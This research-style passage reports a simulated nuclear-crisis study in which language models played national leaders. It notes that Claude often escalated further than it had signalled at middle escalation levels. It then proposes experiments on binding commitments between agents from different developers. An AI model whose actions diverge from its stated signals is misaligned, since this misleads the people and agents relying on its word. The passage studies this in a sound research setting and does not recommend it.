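In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. But Claude's actions did not always match its signals. They matched 84% of the time at low levels of escalation but only 27% of the time at middle levels, where Claude went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. An opponent that relied on Claude's early record would have underestimated how far it would escalate.

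These results show that models from different developers can't safely assume they mean the same thing by a promise. They don't show whether truly binding commitments would make matters better or worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including when a user asks for such a commitment. In April 2026 it reported that the models it had used were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

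A direct test would give agents from different developers a real way to bind themselves in games like Chicken, and vary how quickly others see a commitment. If the calculations above are a good guide, binding should raise the total payoff when commitments are visible immediately and lower it when they aren't. Researchers could also tell agents in advance that their partner will sometimes refuse, and count how many still commit. With the payoffs used here, refusing is worthwhile only if it deters more than about 42% of them from committing. Researchers could test whether safety nets help by comparing agents that adopt one before choosing their demands with agents that adopt one afterwards, and measuring how often they clash and how much payoff they lose in each clash.
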